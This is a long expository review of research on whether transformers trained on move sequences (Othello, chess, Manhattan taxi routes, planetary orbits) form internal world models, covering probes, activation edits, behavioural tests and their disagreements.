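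With the new labels, linear probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly at the best layer, compared with 75.0% under the old labels. Interventions also became simpler. Nanda and colleagues added the probe's "mine" direction for a square to the residual stream at every layer, and the network treated the disc there as the current player's. This left an average of 0.10 errors, about the same as with the earlier method. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc left an average of 0.02.

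The labels suit the task because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players when stated in terms of "my" discs and "your" discs. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer, that drew only on every second move, which separates one player's moves from the other's. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell writes that the nonlinear probes had not impressed her, but that she and some collaborators tried and failed to disprove the linear result.

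Under the definition discussed earlier, the part of the decoded board that counts as learned is who owns each disc. Whether a square is empty is a simple function of the input, because a square that has appeared in the list stays occupied. Othello-GPT has this information with 98.9% accuracy after the attention step of its first layer.

### Traces of the previous position

The activations carry information about both the current board and how the last move changed it. Nanda and colleagues trained a linear probe to identify the discs that the last move had flipped, and it reached an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of about 97 out of 100. When they subtracted the "flipped" direction for one of those discs, the network's predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal if the disc had not flipped, with 0.49 errors on average instead of 1.69. So the representation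 of the change affects the network's next prediction.

Unlike U, a transformer cannot keep a board and update it move by move over a whole game. Each layer can use only the output of earlier layers, including at earlier tokens. If the board after move 20 is complete only at the fifth layer, the first five layers cannot use it when they process move 21. Nanda and colleagues point out that updating the board one move at a time would take about as many layers as there are moves, up to 60. Othello-GPT has eight layers, so it has to work out most of the board afresh from the list of moves.

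Li and colleagues also found that probes of moderate size read a square best when it had been in its current state for some time but not too long. They infer that the network takes a while to represent a change fully and later starts to lose that information. The accuracy of its record of the present board therefore depends on when each square last changed.

### A board from many local rules

In mid-2024, student researchers following up Nanda's work proposed that Othello-GPT computes the board with a "bag of heuristics", the explanation Mitchell cites, instead of updating it step by step. Each rule covers a small part of the board. One neuron in the second layer implements roughly the rule that if A4 was just played, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 are marked as "theirs". This is often right, because a disc on A4 that traps B4 and C4 must have another disc of the same colour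 at the far end, on D4. But the rule does not check who owned B4 and C4, and A4 may have been legal because of a diagonal instead. Other neurons then have to correct the error.

Mitchell's doubts about abstract world models rest partly on this finding. She compares the network to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' positions by adding circles upon circles, rather than to a modern orrery. A person who understands trapping can apply it anywhere on the board, whereas the rule about A4 covers only four squares. She suspects that people form compact models partly because their memory and energy are limited, and that a network with millions of parameters has room to store many specific rules instead.

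The objection is strong against the claim that Othello-GPT has learned the update rule U in a general form, but much weaker against the claim that the network represents the board, a claim Mitchell accepts. The output of the students' rule is part of the board representation that the linear probes decode. On Andreas's scale, the network has a good map of the current position, but the process that produces the map may be nothing like an orrery's few gears.

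Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, show how a model can use both rules and a representation of the board. They tried to predict each neuron's activation with a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the current board and the last move. In the sixth layer (layer 5, counting from zero), the trees explained at least 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of 2,048 neurons. Many of these neurons detect a pattern that makes a particular move legal, such as a trapped line along one diagonal. Earlier layers mostly build the representation of the board, and these neurons apply local rules to it.

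To test this, they switched off the neurons associated with one pattern and looked at positions where only that pattern made a move legal. For squares away from the centre, the move's probability fell to less than a tenth of its original value in 34% of cases, compared with 8% when a different pattern made the same move legal. So the neurons do what their trees describe, but in most positions the network could still find the move in other ways.

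Nanda and colleagues had already seen signs of this. From about the thirtieth move on, the network often computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the correct board. Late in a game, few squares are empty and many of those are legal, so cruder cues may be enough to predict legal moves. But editing the network's internal board in the second half of the game still changed the predictions almost as reliably as before, averaging 0.11 errors, compared with 1.99 without the edit. The network seems to use both the board and cruder cues.

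A collection of local rules is also closer to an algorithm than it sounds. An ordinary program for finding legal moves performs a long series of local checks, and a machine that had to do them all at once would need separate parts for separate squares. But the program generates all its checks from one short rule, and nobody has shown whether a similarly short description generates Othello-GPT's rules. If none does, it is reasonable for Mitchell to expect that the network would fail on a changed board.

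### Other networks and other rules

Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, to predict Othello moves. They conclude that all seven learned the layout of the board, with up to 99% accuracy on a test that uses no labelled boards, and that the models' board features were highly similar. This makes it less likely that the original result was an accident of one architecture. However, models may share features that none of them uses to predict moves, so interventions are still needed to show use. The models also had to be trained on Othello first, so the result does not show that they learned the board from ordinary text.

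The original probes treat "C4 is mine" and "D4 is mine" as two unrelated directions. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) treats squares and owners as separate concepts and looks for a code that combines them. Such a code would make the model's representation of the board more systematic than 64 independent readings, even if the model fills in the board using local rules.

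Chawla and colleagues tested how much the representation depends on one set of rules. They trained networks on mixtures of ordinary Othello and a variant, such as one in which a move flips only the two outermost discs in a trapped line. The same list of moves can then lead to different boards in the two games, and the network has to allow for both until a move is legal in only one of them. The directions for the two boards were nearly the same, and probes trained on one game could edit the network's representation of the other game's board almost as well as probes trained on that other game.

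A separate, small group of components in the middle layers marked the squares on which the two games disagreed. Chawla and colleagues steered these components in games that were still ambiguous, and measured the probability the network gave to moves legal in only one of the two games. Moves legal only in ordinary Othello received 0.48 of that probability before steering, 0.68 after steering towards ordinary Othello, and 0.01 after steering towards the variant. This is some evidence that the network represents which update rule applies as well as the board that results.

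In another mixture, the two games had the same rules but scrambled names for the squares. The directions for the two boards looked unrelated at first (a similarity of about 0.03, where 1 means identical), but a single rotation brought them to 0.98. Random directions reached only 0.68 after the same procedure. The network had evidently learned one board structure and mapped both sets of names to it. This structure is more abstract than the phrase "bag of heuristics" suggests, though the result doesn't show that the rules would extend to squares outside the training data.

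In the most recent study, *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that linear probes on Othello-GPT's activations could distinguish legal from illegal moves. The probes could also tell apart three kinds of violation: playing on an occupied square, trapping no opposing discs, and playing out of turn. A cruder measure, based only on how far the activations shift from one move to the next, gave a randomly chosen illegal move a higher score than a legal one about 68% of the time. Both results are correlational, and Cao and colleagues leave interventions to future work.

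They also found that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves rises during a game, reaching 7.1% at move 58. The 0.01% error rate does not reflect this because it is based only on the network's most probable move.

### A chess network and its players

Othello-GPT's most convincing results come from the version trained on random games. The version trained on championship games did worse, and Nanda and colleagues' methods gave poor results on it, so it was unclear whether a network could learn the board from games that people play. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the championship version had seen too few games. He trained two networks, with 8 and 16 layers, on 16 million human chess games from the website Lichess, about 120 times as many as in the larger of the two championship Othello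 collections.

The networks read the games character by character, in standard notation. "Nf3" means that a knight moves to f3, but omits its starting square. The larger network made legal moves 99.8% of the time. In a sample of 100 of its games, every game differed from all the training games by the tenth turn, so the network was not copying them.

Karvonen's linear probes sorted each square into one of 13 classes, one for empty squares and one for each of the six kinds of piece on either side. Probes on the larger network were right for 99.6% of squares, compared with 74.7% for probes on an untrained network. The untrained figure is high because many squares are predictable: they are often empty or still hold their starting pieces.

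He found a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted its direction from the activations. This removed the piece from the internal board but not from the list of moves. He then checked whether the network's moves were legal on a board without that piece. Across 5,000 positions, 92.0% were legal, compared with 40.5% without the edit, when the network often moved the missing piece. The edit also blurred neighbouring pieces in the decoded board, which may explain some of the remaining illegal moves.

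Strong and weak players may move differently in the same position, so a network predicts the moves in human games better if it estimates the players' skill. It must infer skill from the moves so far, but unlike the position of a piece, skill doesn't change from move to move. Chess players have Elo ratings, calculated from their results. A linear probe could tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, against 69.3% for an untrained network.

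To test whether the network uses this estimate, Karvonen averaged its activations over 2,000 games between strong players, subtracted the average for 2,000 games between weak ones, and added or subtracted the difference while the network played. Its opponent was the chess program Stockfish at its lowest level. These are the win rates of the larger network:

| Start of the game | No edit | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
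|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

After 20 random moves, the network played far worse than usual, and adding skill restored much of its strength. This is probably because random moves resemble those of poor players, so the network predicts more poor moves. The skill probe classified 99.4% of such games as low-skill. The network's bad play therefore does not show that it cannot find better moves.

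### From games to text

These experiments show that a network trained only to predict the next token can represent the situation behind the tokens. Othello-GPT and the chess networks represent the current board position, which they were never shown, and use it to predict moves. The experiments show much less about how often this happens in a model trained on general text.

Every token in an Othello list is a move that changes the board, and the next token depends only on the board and chance, whereas many words in a story depend little on the situation it describes. Writers also leave out actions and make mistakes, and a text rarely determines the whole situation. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) studies poker, which is slightly closer to ordinary text because the record of play leaves some cards unknown.

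Even in Othello, the training data made a large difference. Cao and colleagues cite a test by Vafa and colleagues in which the network trained on championship games accepted a move after one opening and rejected it after another that led to the same board. When the testers replaced a small share of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. The network trained on random games did not have these problems. Karvonen's chess results suggest that a network can also learn a usable representation of the board from human games if it has enough of them, but comparing chess with Othello cannot isolate the effect of quantity.

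Chawla and colleagues found a similar dependence within a single network. In one of their variants, trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour. Lists that are legal in both this game and ordinary Othello become extremely rare in training after about a dozen moves. On such lists, probes at the fifth layer were about 99% accurate for the ordinary board but only about 67% accurate for the variant's board. The network had largely stopped representing a board it almost never needed, even though the moves still determined that board.

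The decoded boards also represent the current position. Predicting the next legal move in a random game requires no plan, and finding look-ahead in chess networks takes different experiments. An edit to the board that changes the next move does not show that the network would rely on its board when learning a new task, which researchers have tested separately on Othello. As intermediate steps toward language, Li and colleagues suggested studying language models whose training text happens to include game transcripts, and generating ordinary sentences from a simulated world whose state the experimenter knows.

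## Taxi routes in Manhattan: a faulty map or a faulty use of one

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) devised the test that the championship Othello network failed, but they applied it mainly to street directions in Manhattan. They trained transformers on lists of turns and concluded that these networks were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City". In September 2026, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas examined the activations of one of the same networks in *World Modeling in Transformers* and found an accurate map inside it. The two groups agree that the network makes mistakes but disagree about whether a bad map causes them.

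The state here is the taxi's current intersection and destination, and a transition is a move along one street. "World model" means the street map, that is, which intersections exist and where each turn from them leads.

### Turn-by-turn directions

The map of Manhattan that Vafa and colleagues used has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each street is labeled with one of eight compass directions. A training example might consist of two intersection numbers, 820 and 415, followed by the directions east, east and north-east, and an end-of-route marker. The only intersections it identifies are the origin and the destination, so a network has to infer every location in between.

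They built three sets of routes and trained a separate network on each:

| Training routes | How they built them | Number of routes | Number of tokens | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | the shortest route between the two ends of a real taxi ride | 2.9 million | 120 million | 12 layers, 89.3 million parameters |
| Noisy shortest paths | the same, after randomly lengthening streets to imitate traffic | 31 million | 1.7 billion | 48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters |
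| Random walks | a random turn at every intersection | 91 million | 4.7 billion | 48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters |

All three networks did well by the usual measures. Given a pair of intersections that had not occurred together in training, they wrote a legal route 96% to 99% of the time. Of the shortest-path network's routes, 97% were the shortest possible. The networks' top prediction for the next turn was almost always legal. A linear probe could read the current intersection from the last layer with 91%, 92% and 99% accuracy respectively.

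Vafa and colleagues thought these measures were too easy to satisfy. Their example was a simplified Connect Four, in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. If the grid has 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random, without tracking the game, picks a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full. A high rate of legal next moves is therefore weak evidence that a network represents the position.

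### Same corner, same continuations

A square with two-way streets along its four sides illustrates their criterion. A taxi that starts in the north-west corner can go east and then south, or south and then east. Both routes end in the south-east corner, so any continuation that is legal after one is legal after the other. If a network accepts "north, west" after only one of them, it is not treating them as routes to the same place. A network with the right map must also accept "west" after the taxi has gone only east, to the north-east corner, and reject it after the taxi has gone only south, to the south-west corner.

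A single turn is enough to tell any two corners apart on this grid, but it may not be on a long avenue. A taxi can go east or west from either of two neighbouring corners in the middle of the avenue, and the corners may differ only in how many blocks it can go before the avenue ends. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classic result about systems with finitely many states, guarantees that for any two states, some continuation tells them apart (provided the description has no redundant states). That continuation can be long, so a test must cover more than the next turn.

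To turn this into scores, Vafa and colleagues say that a network accepts a continuation if it gives every token in it a probability above a threshold, normally 1%. Let W(q) be the set of continuations that are legal from state q, and M(s) the set that the network accepts after route s. Suppose routes s₁ and s₂ lead to states q₁ and q₂. The true boundary, B_W, contains the shortest continuations that are legal from q₁ but not from q₂. The network's boundary, B_M, contains the shortest ones that it accepts after s₁ but not after s₂. Then

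distinction recall = the share of B_W that is in M(s₁) but not in M(s₂),

distinction precision = the share of B_M that is in W(q₁) but not in W(q₂).

Recall falls when the network misses real differences between two places, and precision falls when it makes differences that are not real.

The compression score compares two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, so the same continuations are valid after both. A pair of routes scores 1 if the network's boundary is empty and 0 otherwise. In practice, 30 complete continuations were sampled after the first route, and each was checked after the second. The pair scores 0 if any token in any of the 30 falls below the threshold.

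| Training routes | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| True map | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The random-walk network distinguished different places almost perfectly, but about half the time it failed to allow the same continuations after two routes to the same place. It scored 100% when the test covered only the next turn, so its failures appeared only over several moves. The network's compression score also depended on the threshold, rising from 0.16 at 10% to 0.99 at one in a million. At the lower threshold, however, the network accepted so many continuations that its distinction recall fell to 0.11, and it did not pass both halves of the test at any threshold tested.

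### Impossible streets and failed detours

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that the network's routes imply. They had the random-walk network write routes for 6,400 random pairs of intersections and fed these to a program that reconstructs streets. The program uses real streets wherever it can and adds a false one only when a route takes a turn that does not exist. The resulting map was a tangle, with some streets labelled north-west that ran east and others that could exist only as flyovers above the neighbouring blocks.

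A few random errors in writing out routes might in principle produce such a tangle even if the network's map were correct. To test this, the researchers took correct routes and relabelled turns at random, as often as the network made errors. The map reconstructed from these routes was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors were not like random copying errors.

Then they added detours, replacing some of the network's proposed turns with other legal ones. When they replaced 75% of the turns with random legal ones, the random-walk network still completed a valid route 74% of the time. This fell to 51% when each replacement was the legal turn to which the network assigned the lowest probability. The shortest-path network was far more fragile. Replacing only 1% of its turns reduced its valid routes from 99% to 69% with random detours and 66% with unlikely ones.

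### The map inside the random-walk network

Beckmann and colleagues studied the random-walk network. For each intersection, they averaged the network's activations over many visits and subtracted the average over all intersections. They treated the difference, a direction in activation space, as the *feature* for that intersection. To read the taxi's location in new rides, they found the intersection whose average was closest to the network's current activations. At layer 18, this worked at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

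That result alone adds little, because the original probe had already reached 99%. The more important evidence comes from an edit they call teleportation. Suppose a destination D is one block north of intersection X and one block east of intersection T. The network reads a route that brings the taxi to X, so its next move should be north. At layer 11, they subtract the feature u_X from the activations h at the latest move and add the feature u_T:

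h ← h + 1.5 u_T − 1.5 u_X

If the network uses these features to choose its moves, it should now go east, although the written route is unchanged. In 200 such scenes, it made the move from T to D 93.0% of the time. It never did so when the activations were left alone, and did so 8.0% of the time when the features of random intersections were used. In a further test of 4,202 intersections, teleporting the taxi there worked in at least one scene for 99.3% of them and in more than half the scenes for 94.0%.

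A feature also encodes which turns are legal at its intersection. Passing a feature directly through the step that turns the network's final activations into token probabilities gave exactly the right set of legal turns for 99.4% of intersections. But legal turns alone don't make a map, because they don't show where each turn leads, so the researchers tested the streets in two ways.

In the steering test, the researchers replaced most of the activations for a short route with averages, so that the activations no longer described a particular ride. They then inserted the feature for one intersection, gave the network a turn to take, and checked which intersection's feature grew the most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of the 8,934 streets tested, and among the top five of 4,516 intersections for 93.3%.

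The probing test used a separate linear probe for each of the eight directions. Each probe predicted, from the model's activations during an ordinary ride, which intersection a turn in that direction would lead to, whether or not the taxi took that turn. At intersections left out of their training, the probes were correct 89.2% of the time, compared with 0.03% for probes trained on shuffled answers.

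These two tests concern transitions, on which the board-game experiments gave much less evidence. The steering test is more direct because it relies on the network's own processing to get from one intersection to the next. It is also erratic. In a smaller network that Beckmann and colleagues followed through training, the top-five score fell from 59.3% to 32.2% while the network's navigation and probing score both improved. They suspect that the artificial setup suits a trained network badly, and they treat success on the test as evidence that the network has stored the streets, but not failure as evidence that it hasn't.

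### A running position and a compass

To use a map, a driver also has to know where the car is and which way to go. Beckmann and colleagues found that the network keeps a running estimate of the taxi's position. On rides of 27 to 34 moves, they erased the position information stored at all earlier tokens, and their accuracy in reading the current intersection fell from 99.8% to 14.8%. Accuracy was 60.0% when they kept the most recent position, 91.7% when they kept the last six, and 99.2% when they kept the last twenty. Erasing information about the taxi's past turns made almost no difference (99.0%).

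The network therefore represents the taxi's past and present positions, and it needs the past ones to compute the present one. Othello-GPT, by contrast, has to compute most of the board from scratch. But the taxi network cannot cover 30 moves by layer 18 if it adds only one per layer, so it must combine several moves in at least one layer.

The network represents direction with a "goal compass," a plane in activation space where the angle corresponds to the bearing of the destination. The bearing read from it was off by a median of 18.1°. Setting the compass to a chosen bearing at every move made the taxi drive that way. Removing the compass left more than 99% of moves legal, but for destinations 18 to 32 moves away, the share of rides that arrived fell from 94% to 23%. The compass gives the bearing of the destination but not the intersections along the way.

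Another direction in the activations controls how much the taxi wanders. The network learned to imitate random walks, so its successful routes in one set of trials averaged 3.72 times the length of the shortest route. Pushing the activations along this direction cut that to 1.26 times, though the share of rides that reached their destination fell from 94.7% to 88.6%. Like the chess network that played badly after random moves, this network can perform better than it ordinarily does.

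### How a good map produces illegal moves

Beckmann and colleagues' explanation of the errors depends on *superposition*. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), following Elhage and colleagues (2022), defines this as a model encoding more features than it has neurons. The directions of that many features cannot all be at right angles, and features whose directions are not at right angles interfere with each other. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) explains that each active feature slightly activates the others, and the network has to correct for this.

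The taxi network has features for 4,516 intersections but only 1,600 dimensions, and 90% of the variation among the features lies in 244 of those dimensions. The average angle between a feature and its nearest neighbour is 48.1°, which has a cosine of about 0.67. If the signal for the true intersection has a strength of 500, the nearest neighbour gets about 335. Noise, meaning other activity in the same dimensions, would have to exceed the difference of 165 to put the wrong intersection ahead. If the true signal weakens to 170, the difference is only about 56, which is within the range of typical noise in the rides examined (50 to 90).

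So the error rate depends on what weakens the signal. For the reconstructed map, Vafa's team had used destinations a median of 32 moves from the origin, whereas the median in training was 9. A wandering taxi with a distant destination often ends up in a situation that training almost never covers, with at least 60 moves behind it and at least 20 still to go. Such states make up 0.1% of those in training and 5.4% of those in the test, but 57.4% of the departures from real streets begin in them. The signal drops sharply there. Overall, the network made an illegal move on 8.5% of rides, in four main ways:

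| Failure | Share of illegal moves | What happens | Illegal probability removed by clearing the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal slip | 25% | a wrong intersection with an overlapping feature becomes the most active | 80% |
| Silent slip | 24% | the true intersection stays the most active, but others also promote their own legal moves | 90% |
| Full corruption | 29% | an intersection whose feature hardly overlaps with the true one becomes the most active | 63% |
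| Give-up slip | 16% | late in a long ride, a signal to stop appears and the noise is unusually high | 74% |

Most of the remaining illegal moves were very improbable ones selected by random sampling. Beckmann and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse. When they weakened the signal and added noise in rides that were going well, the network began to make illegal moves. Interference was already known to be able to cause errors in other networks. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) shows that deliberately altered inputs can exploit it, but does not establish how often interference is the main cause.

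The arrangement of the features limits the damage from a slip. If the taxi is at a corner where it can go north or east, and the most active feature belongs to a distant corner with the same legal moves, the network has the wrong location but its next move will still be legal. Such cases are common because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar features. There are 104 sets of legal moves, and 91% of intersections have a feature closer to the average feature for their own set than to the average for any other. The mildest slips typically led to an intersection with the same legal moves as the true one, while fatal slips led to one that shared about a third of them. After a mild slip, the stored earlier positions give the network a chance to recover, and 67.8% of all slips in these rides ended within five moves.

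A 2025 study by Vafa and colleagues, best known for its work on planetary orbits, counted this kind of grouping against sequence models. In the taxi network, the grouping exists alongside features that identify individual intersections. In the smaller network, the grouping also appeared first. Beckmann and colleagues could read the legal moves early in training, before they could reliably tell apart intersections with the same moves.

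If a weak position signal causes the failures, strengthening it should help on all three of the original tests. They added the feature of the true intersection at layer 11 after every move:

| Test | Without the added signal | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Rides that stay on real streets | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Rides that reach the destination despite unlikely detours | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression score | 0.524 | 0.691 |

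Since the experimenters supplied the correct position, these gains show that the rest of the network can use it. The edit removed about two thirds of the failures on the first test, but only about a quarter of those on the second and a third of the shortfall on the third. Interference may account for more than these fractions, because an edit at a single layer may not fully restore the signal, but nobody has shown that it accounts for everything.

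### Networks trained on shortest routes

The case for a good map applies to networks trained on random walks. On the other two networks, the same measurements support the original verdict much better:

| Measurement | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections decoded at least 90% of the time | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Intersections where teleportation works in most scenes | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
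| Correct next intersection in the probing test | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Features that give exactly the right legal moves | 18.1% | 22.3% | 99.4% |
| Typical error when steering by the compass | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° |

These two networks represent direction well enough to be useful, but represent the taxi's location poorly. The first row may make the shortest-path network look worse than it is, because the result depends on how its activations are read. In a separate comparison, a trained linear probe identified the taxi's current intersection with 92.3% accuracy, against 53.9% for the averaged features. But editing the activations along the probe's directions moved the taxi in only 20.5% of scenes, against 35.5% with the averaged features. The network contains much of the information about the taxi's location but appears to make little use of it.

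The kind of route used in training probably explains the contrast. The origin and destination largely determine a shortest route, so a network can often predict the next turn from them without tracking the taxi's location. They reveal much less about the next turn on a random walk, and the network needs the location to predict which turns are legal. Neither the size of the network nor the amount of training explains the contrast. The network trained on noisy shortest paths had the same 48 layers as the random-walk network and processed more tokens, about 8.4 billion against 4.7 billion, because it went through its smaller set of routes five times.

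A small independent experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 on walks around four-by-four grids of points. Every grid had new names for its points, so the network could not store a map in its weights and had to build one from each walk. The network trained on random walks built such a map. On closed loops of 4 to 12 moves, erasing the activations for earlier directions in the early layers ruined its performance, but erasing them from the eighth layer on made no difference, by which point the network had combined the moves into a position. In its last layers, points with the same available moves clustered together, as in the taxi network. The networks trained to find shortest paths depended on the individual directions in every layer. One of them was perfect on the kind of problem it had trained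 on, but found only 3.6% of the paths across a five-by-five grid.

### What a behavioural test can establish

The two studies of the taxi networks use "world model" to mean different things. Vafa and colleagues define it purely by behaviour, so that a network recovers the map if it accepts exactly the legal routes. By that definition, the random-walk network still fails, whatever is found in its activations. But the failure does not establish that the network contains an incoherent map, since a driver with a perfect map who misjudges where the car is will also try to turn into streets that are not there.

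This also suggests why the control with random errors was inconclusive. Relabelling one turn in a correct route leaves the other turns unchanged. But a network that no longer tracks its position correctly may keep producing turns that fit some other place, and these could distort a reconstructed map much more than the same number of isolated errors.

The compression score, which is meant to reveal whether a network treats two routes as ending at the same place, has a similar weakness. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes, of which 94 had failed the test, and in every pair the activations at the end of both routes gave the correct shared intersection. They then took two fixed routes to each of 60 intersections and changed only the destination. The score was 0.98 with destinations one to four moves away and 0.17 with destinations at least 61 moves away. Thirty continuations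 of about 85 moves each involve some 2,550 predictions, and one bad prediction fails the pair. The score therefore depends heavily on how reliably the network predicts moves over long continuations.

A good compression score can also be misleading. Very early in training, the smaller network scored 0.40 because it made much the same mistakes after both routes, although fewer than 2% of its rides stayed on real streets.

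Behavioural tests are still necessary because they show whether the network's directions can be trusted, which finding a map in its activations does not. They are also the only option for outsiders when a company does not let them inspect its model. Vafa and colleagues gave GPT-4 puzzles about three people in three seats. It solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the seating. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which further statements were allowed, and its compression score was 0.21. This shows that GPT-4 handled the possible seatings unreliably. Given the taxi results, it does not show whether GPT-4 failed to represent those seatings or failed to use what it represented.

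### Training a network to predict its own next state

If the trouble lies in keeping track of a position, it might help to train for that directly. An ordinary transformer can look back at any earlier token, so it has no need to gather everything that matters about the past into one place. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, add a second task to training. Let h_t be the transformer's final activations at token t, and x_{t+1} the next token. A small extra network, p, has to predict the transformer's next activations from these two alone:

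ĥ_{t+1} = p(h_t, x_{t+1})

Training reduces the difference between ĥ_{t+1} and the actual h_{t+1}, along with the usual error in predicting tokens. Another loss term pushes the predicted activations toward giving the same token probabilities as the actual ones. In the taxi task, x_{t+1} is a turn, so the extra network learns how a turn changes the internal state, much like the memory network in Ha and Schmidhuber's agent. The transformer has to form internal states that make these changes predictable. After training, it can write routes without the extra network.

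Teoh and colleagues prove that if a model performs both tasks perfectly, h_t contains everything in the past that is relevant to predicting the future, which they call a belief state. In the proof, h_t gives the right probabilities for the next token and, together with that token, gives h_{t+1}. That state gives the right probabilities for the token after that, and so on to the end of the sequence. Predicting the next token alone does not guarantee that h_t is a belief state.

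They trained 48-layer networks on the random walks, with and without the extra task:

| Measurement | Next token only | With next-state prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Valid routes | 97.0% | 98.7% |
| Valid routes with 75% random detours | 85.0% | 95.0% |
| Compression score | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Effective number of dimensions in the final activations | 160.1 | 52.7 |

The reconstructed map also had fewer false streets, and most of those were short. These scores are not comparable with the original 0.50, because Teoh and colleagues trained for six passes through the data instead of one and tested only destinations up to 50 moves away. Not every gain depends on predicting internal states. A network trained to predict several tokens ahead handled detours equally well and used nearly as few dimensions (57.7), though its compression score was only 0.64.

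Beckmann and colleagues compared both networks on the original tests, which have more distant destinations, and found that the extra training on transitions improved the routes only slightly. The compression score rose from 0.523 to 0.556, and the success rate with unlikely detours rose from 77.5% to 78.5%. The internal measurements changed more. The probing test found the correct next intersection 94.8% of the time instead of 81.9%, and the network's most active feature was for the wrong intersection in 0.24% of steps instead of 0.56%. The extra training had given the network a better record of the streets and helped it track its position more steadily.

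## Planetary orbits: accurate prediction without the law of gravity

The taxi tests checked whether a network's own routes made sense. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) instead teach a network a new task that depends on the true state and look at how it generalises. Their main example is planetary motion, because astronomers came to understand it in two stages. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus, which is enough to predict where a planet will be. Isaac Newton later derived those ellipses from a law of force that also applies to many other problems.

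A network could likewise predict a planet's next position by continuing the curve of its past positions, or by computing it from the relative positions, relative velocities and masses that make up the state in Newton's mechanics. Here, "world model" means a representation of that state. A further question is whether the network also computes the force, which determines how the state changes.

### A transformer that predicts orbits

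Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and wrote each one as a sequence of 1,000 positions. They divided each coordinate's range of 100 astronomical units (100 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun) into 7,000 bins, each with its own token. The sequences contain no velocities or masses. A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next position from this data, about 20 billion tokens.

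The model predicted planets' positions very accurately in solar systems it had not seen. One step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the planet's last position. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

### The inductive-bias probe

A few examples never determine how a learner should treat new cases, so every learner favours some ways of generalising over others. This preference is its *inductive bias*. A network that has learned Newton's state should favour functions of that state. The test, called an inductive-bias probe, works as follows for orbits:

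1. Make 100 small tasks. Each has 100 examples, and the correct output is a weighted sum of the six numbers in the state.
2. Fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each task, which means continuing its training so that its weights change.
3. Give all 100 copies the same new inputs and record their outputs.
4. For each pair of inputs, measure how similar the outputs are across the copies.
5. Compare the result with that of an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state and learns the same tasks.

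If m_D(x) is the output for input x after fine-tuning on task D, the similarity of two inputs is

I(x, x′) = −average over D of (m_D(x) − m_D(x′))².

If the network generalises from the state, pairs that are similar for the oracle should also be similar for the network, but they mostly weren't. The transformer often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for nearly identical ones.

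The inductive-bias probe changes the network and tests what it does with a new task, whereas an ordinary probe leaves the network unchanged. With the inductive-bias probe, the experimenter does not have to guess how the network encodes the state, so a mistake like labelling Othello discs by colour instead of by owner cannot affect the result.

An ordinary probe can also fail to detect errors in a model's dynamics. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) showed this in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, using a simulation of a pole on a cart. They kept a perfect encoding of the state but added noise to the transitions. Probes still recovered the state perfectly, but planning with the model got worse.

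### The forces it predicted

Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its star as F = G m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer to predict this force along the orbits of the eight planets of our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points. They scaled the forces so that the largest on each orbit was 1, which removes the masses from the problem. The true force always points towards the Sun, but many of the predicted forces did not. An oracle that copied from the most similar labelled states did well with the same number of labels.

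They then fine-tuned the network on the size of the force in about 9,000 other systems. A planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit, so a network can barely infer it from positions. They therefore also supplied the force at two points on each test orbit, after which only the distance varied. Finally, they used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on five samples of the network's predictions:

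| Sample | Formula found for the force |
|---|---|
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the formulas don't contain the distance at all. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples.

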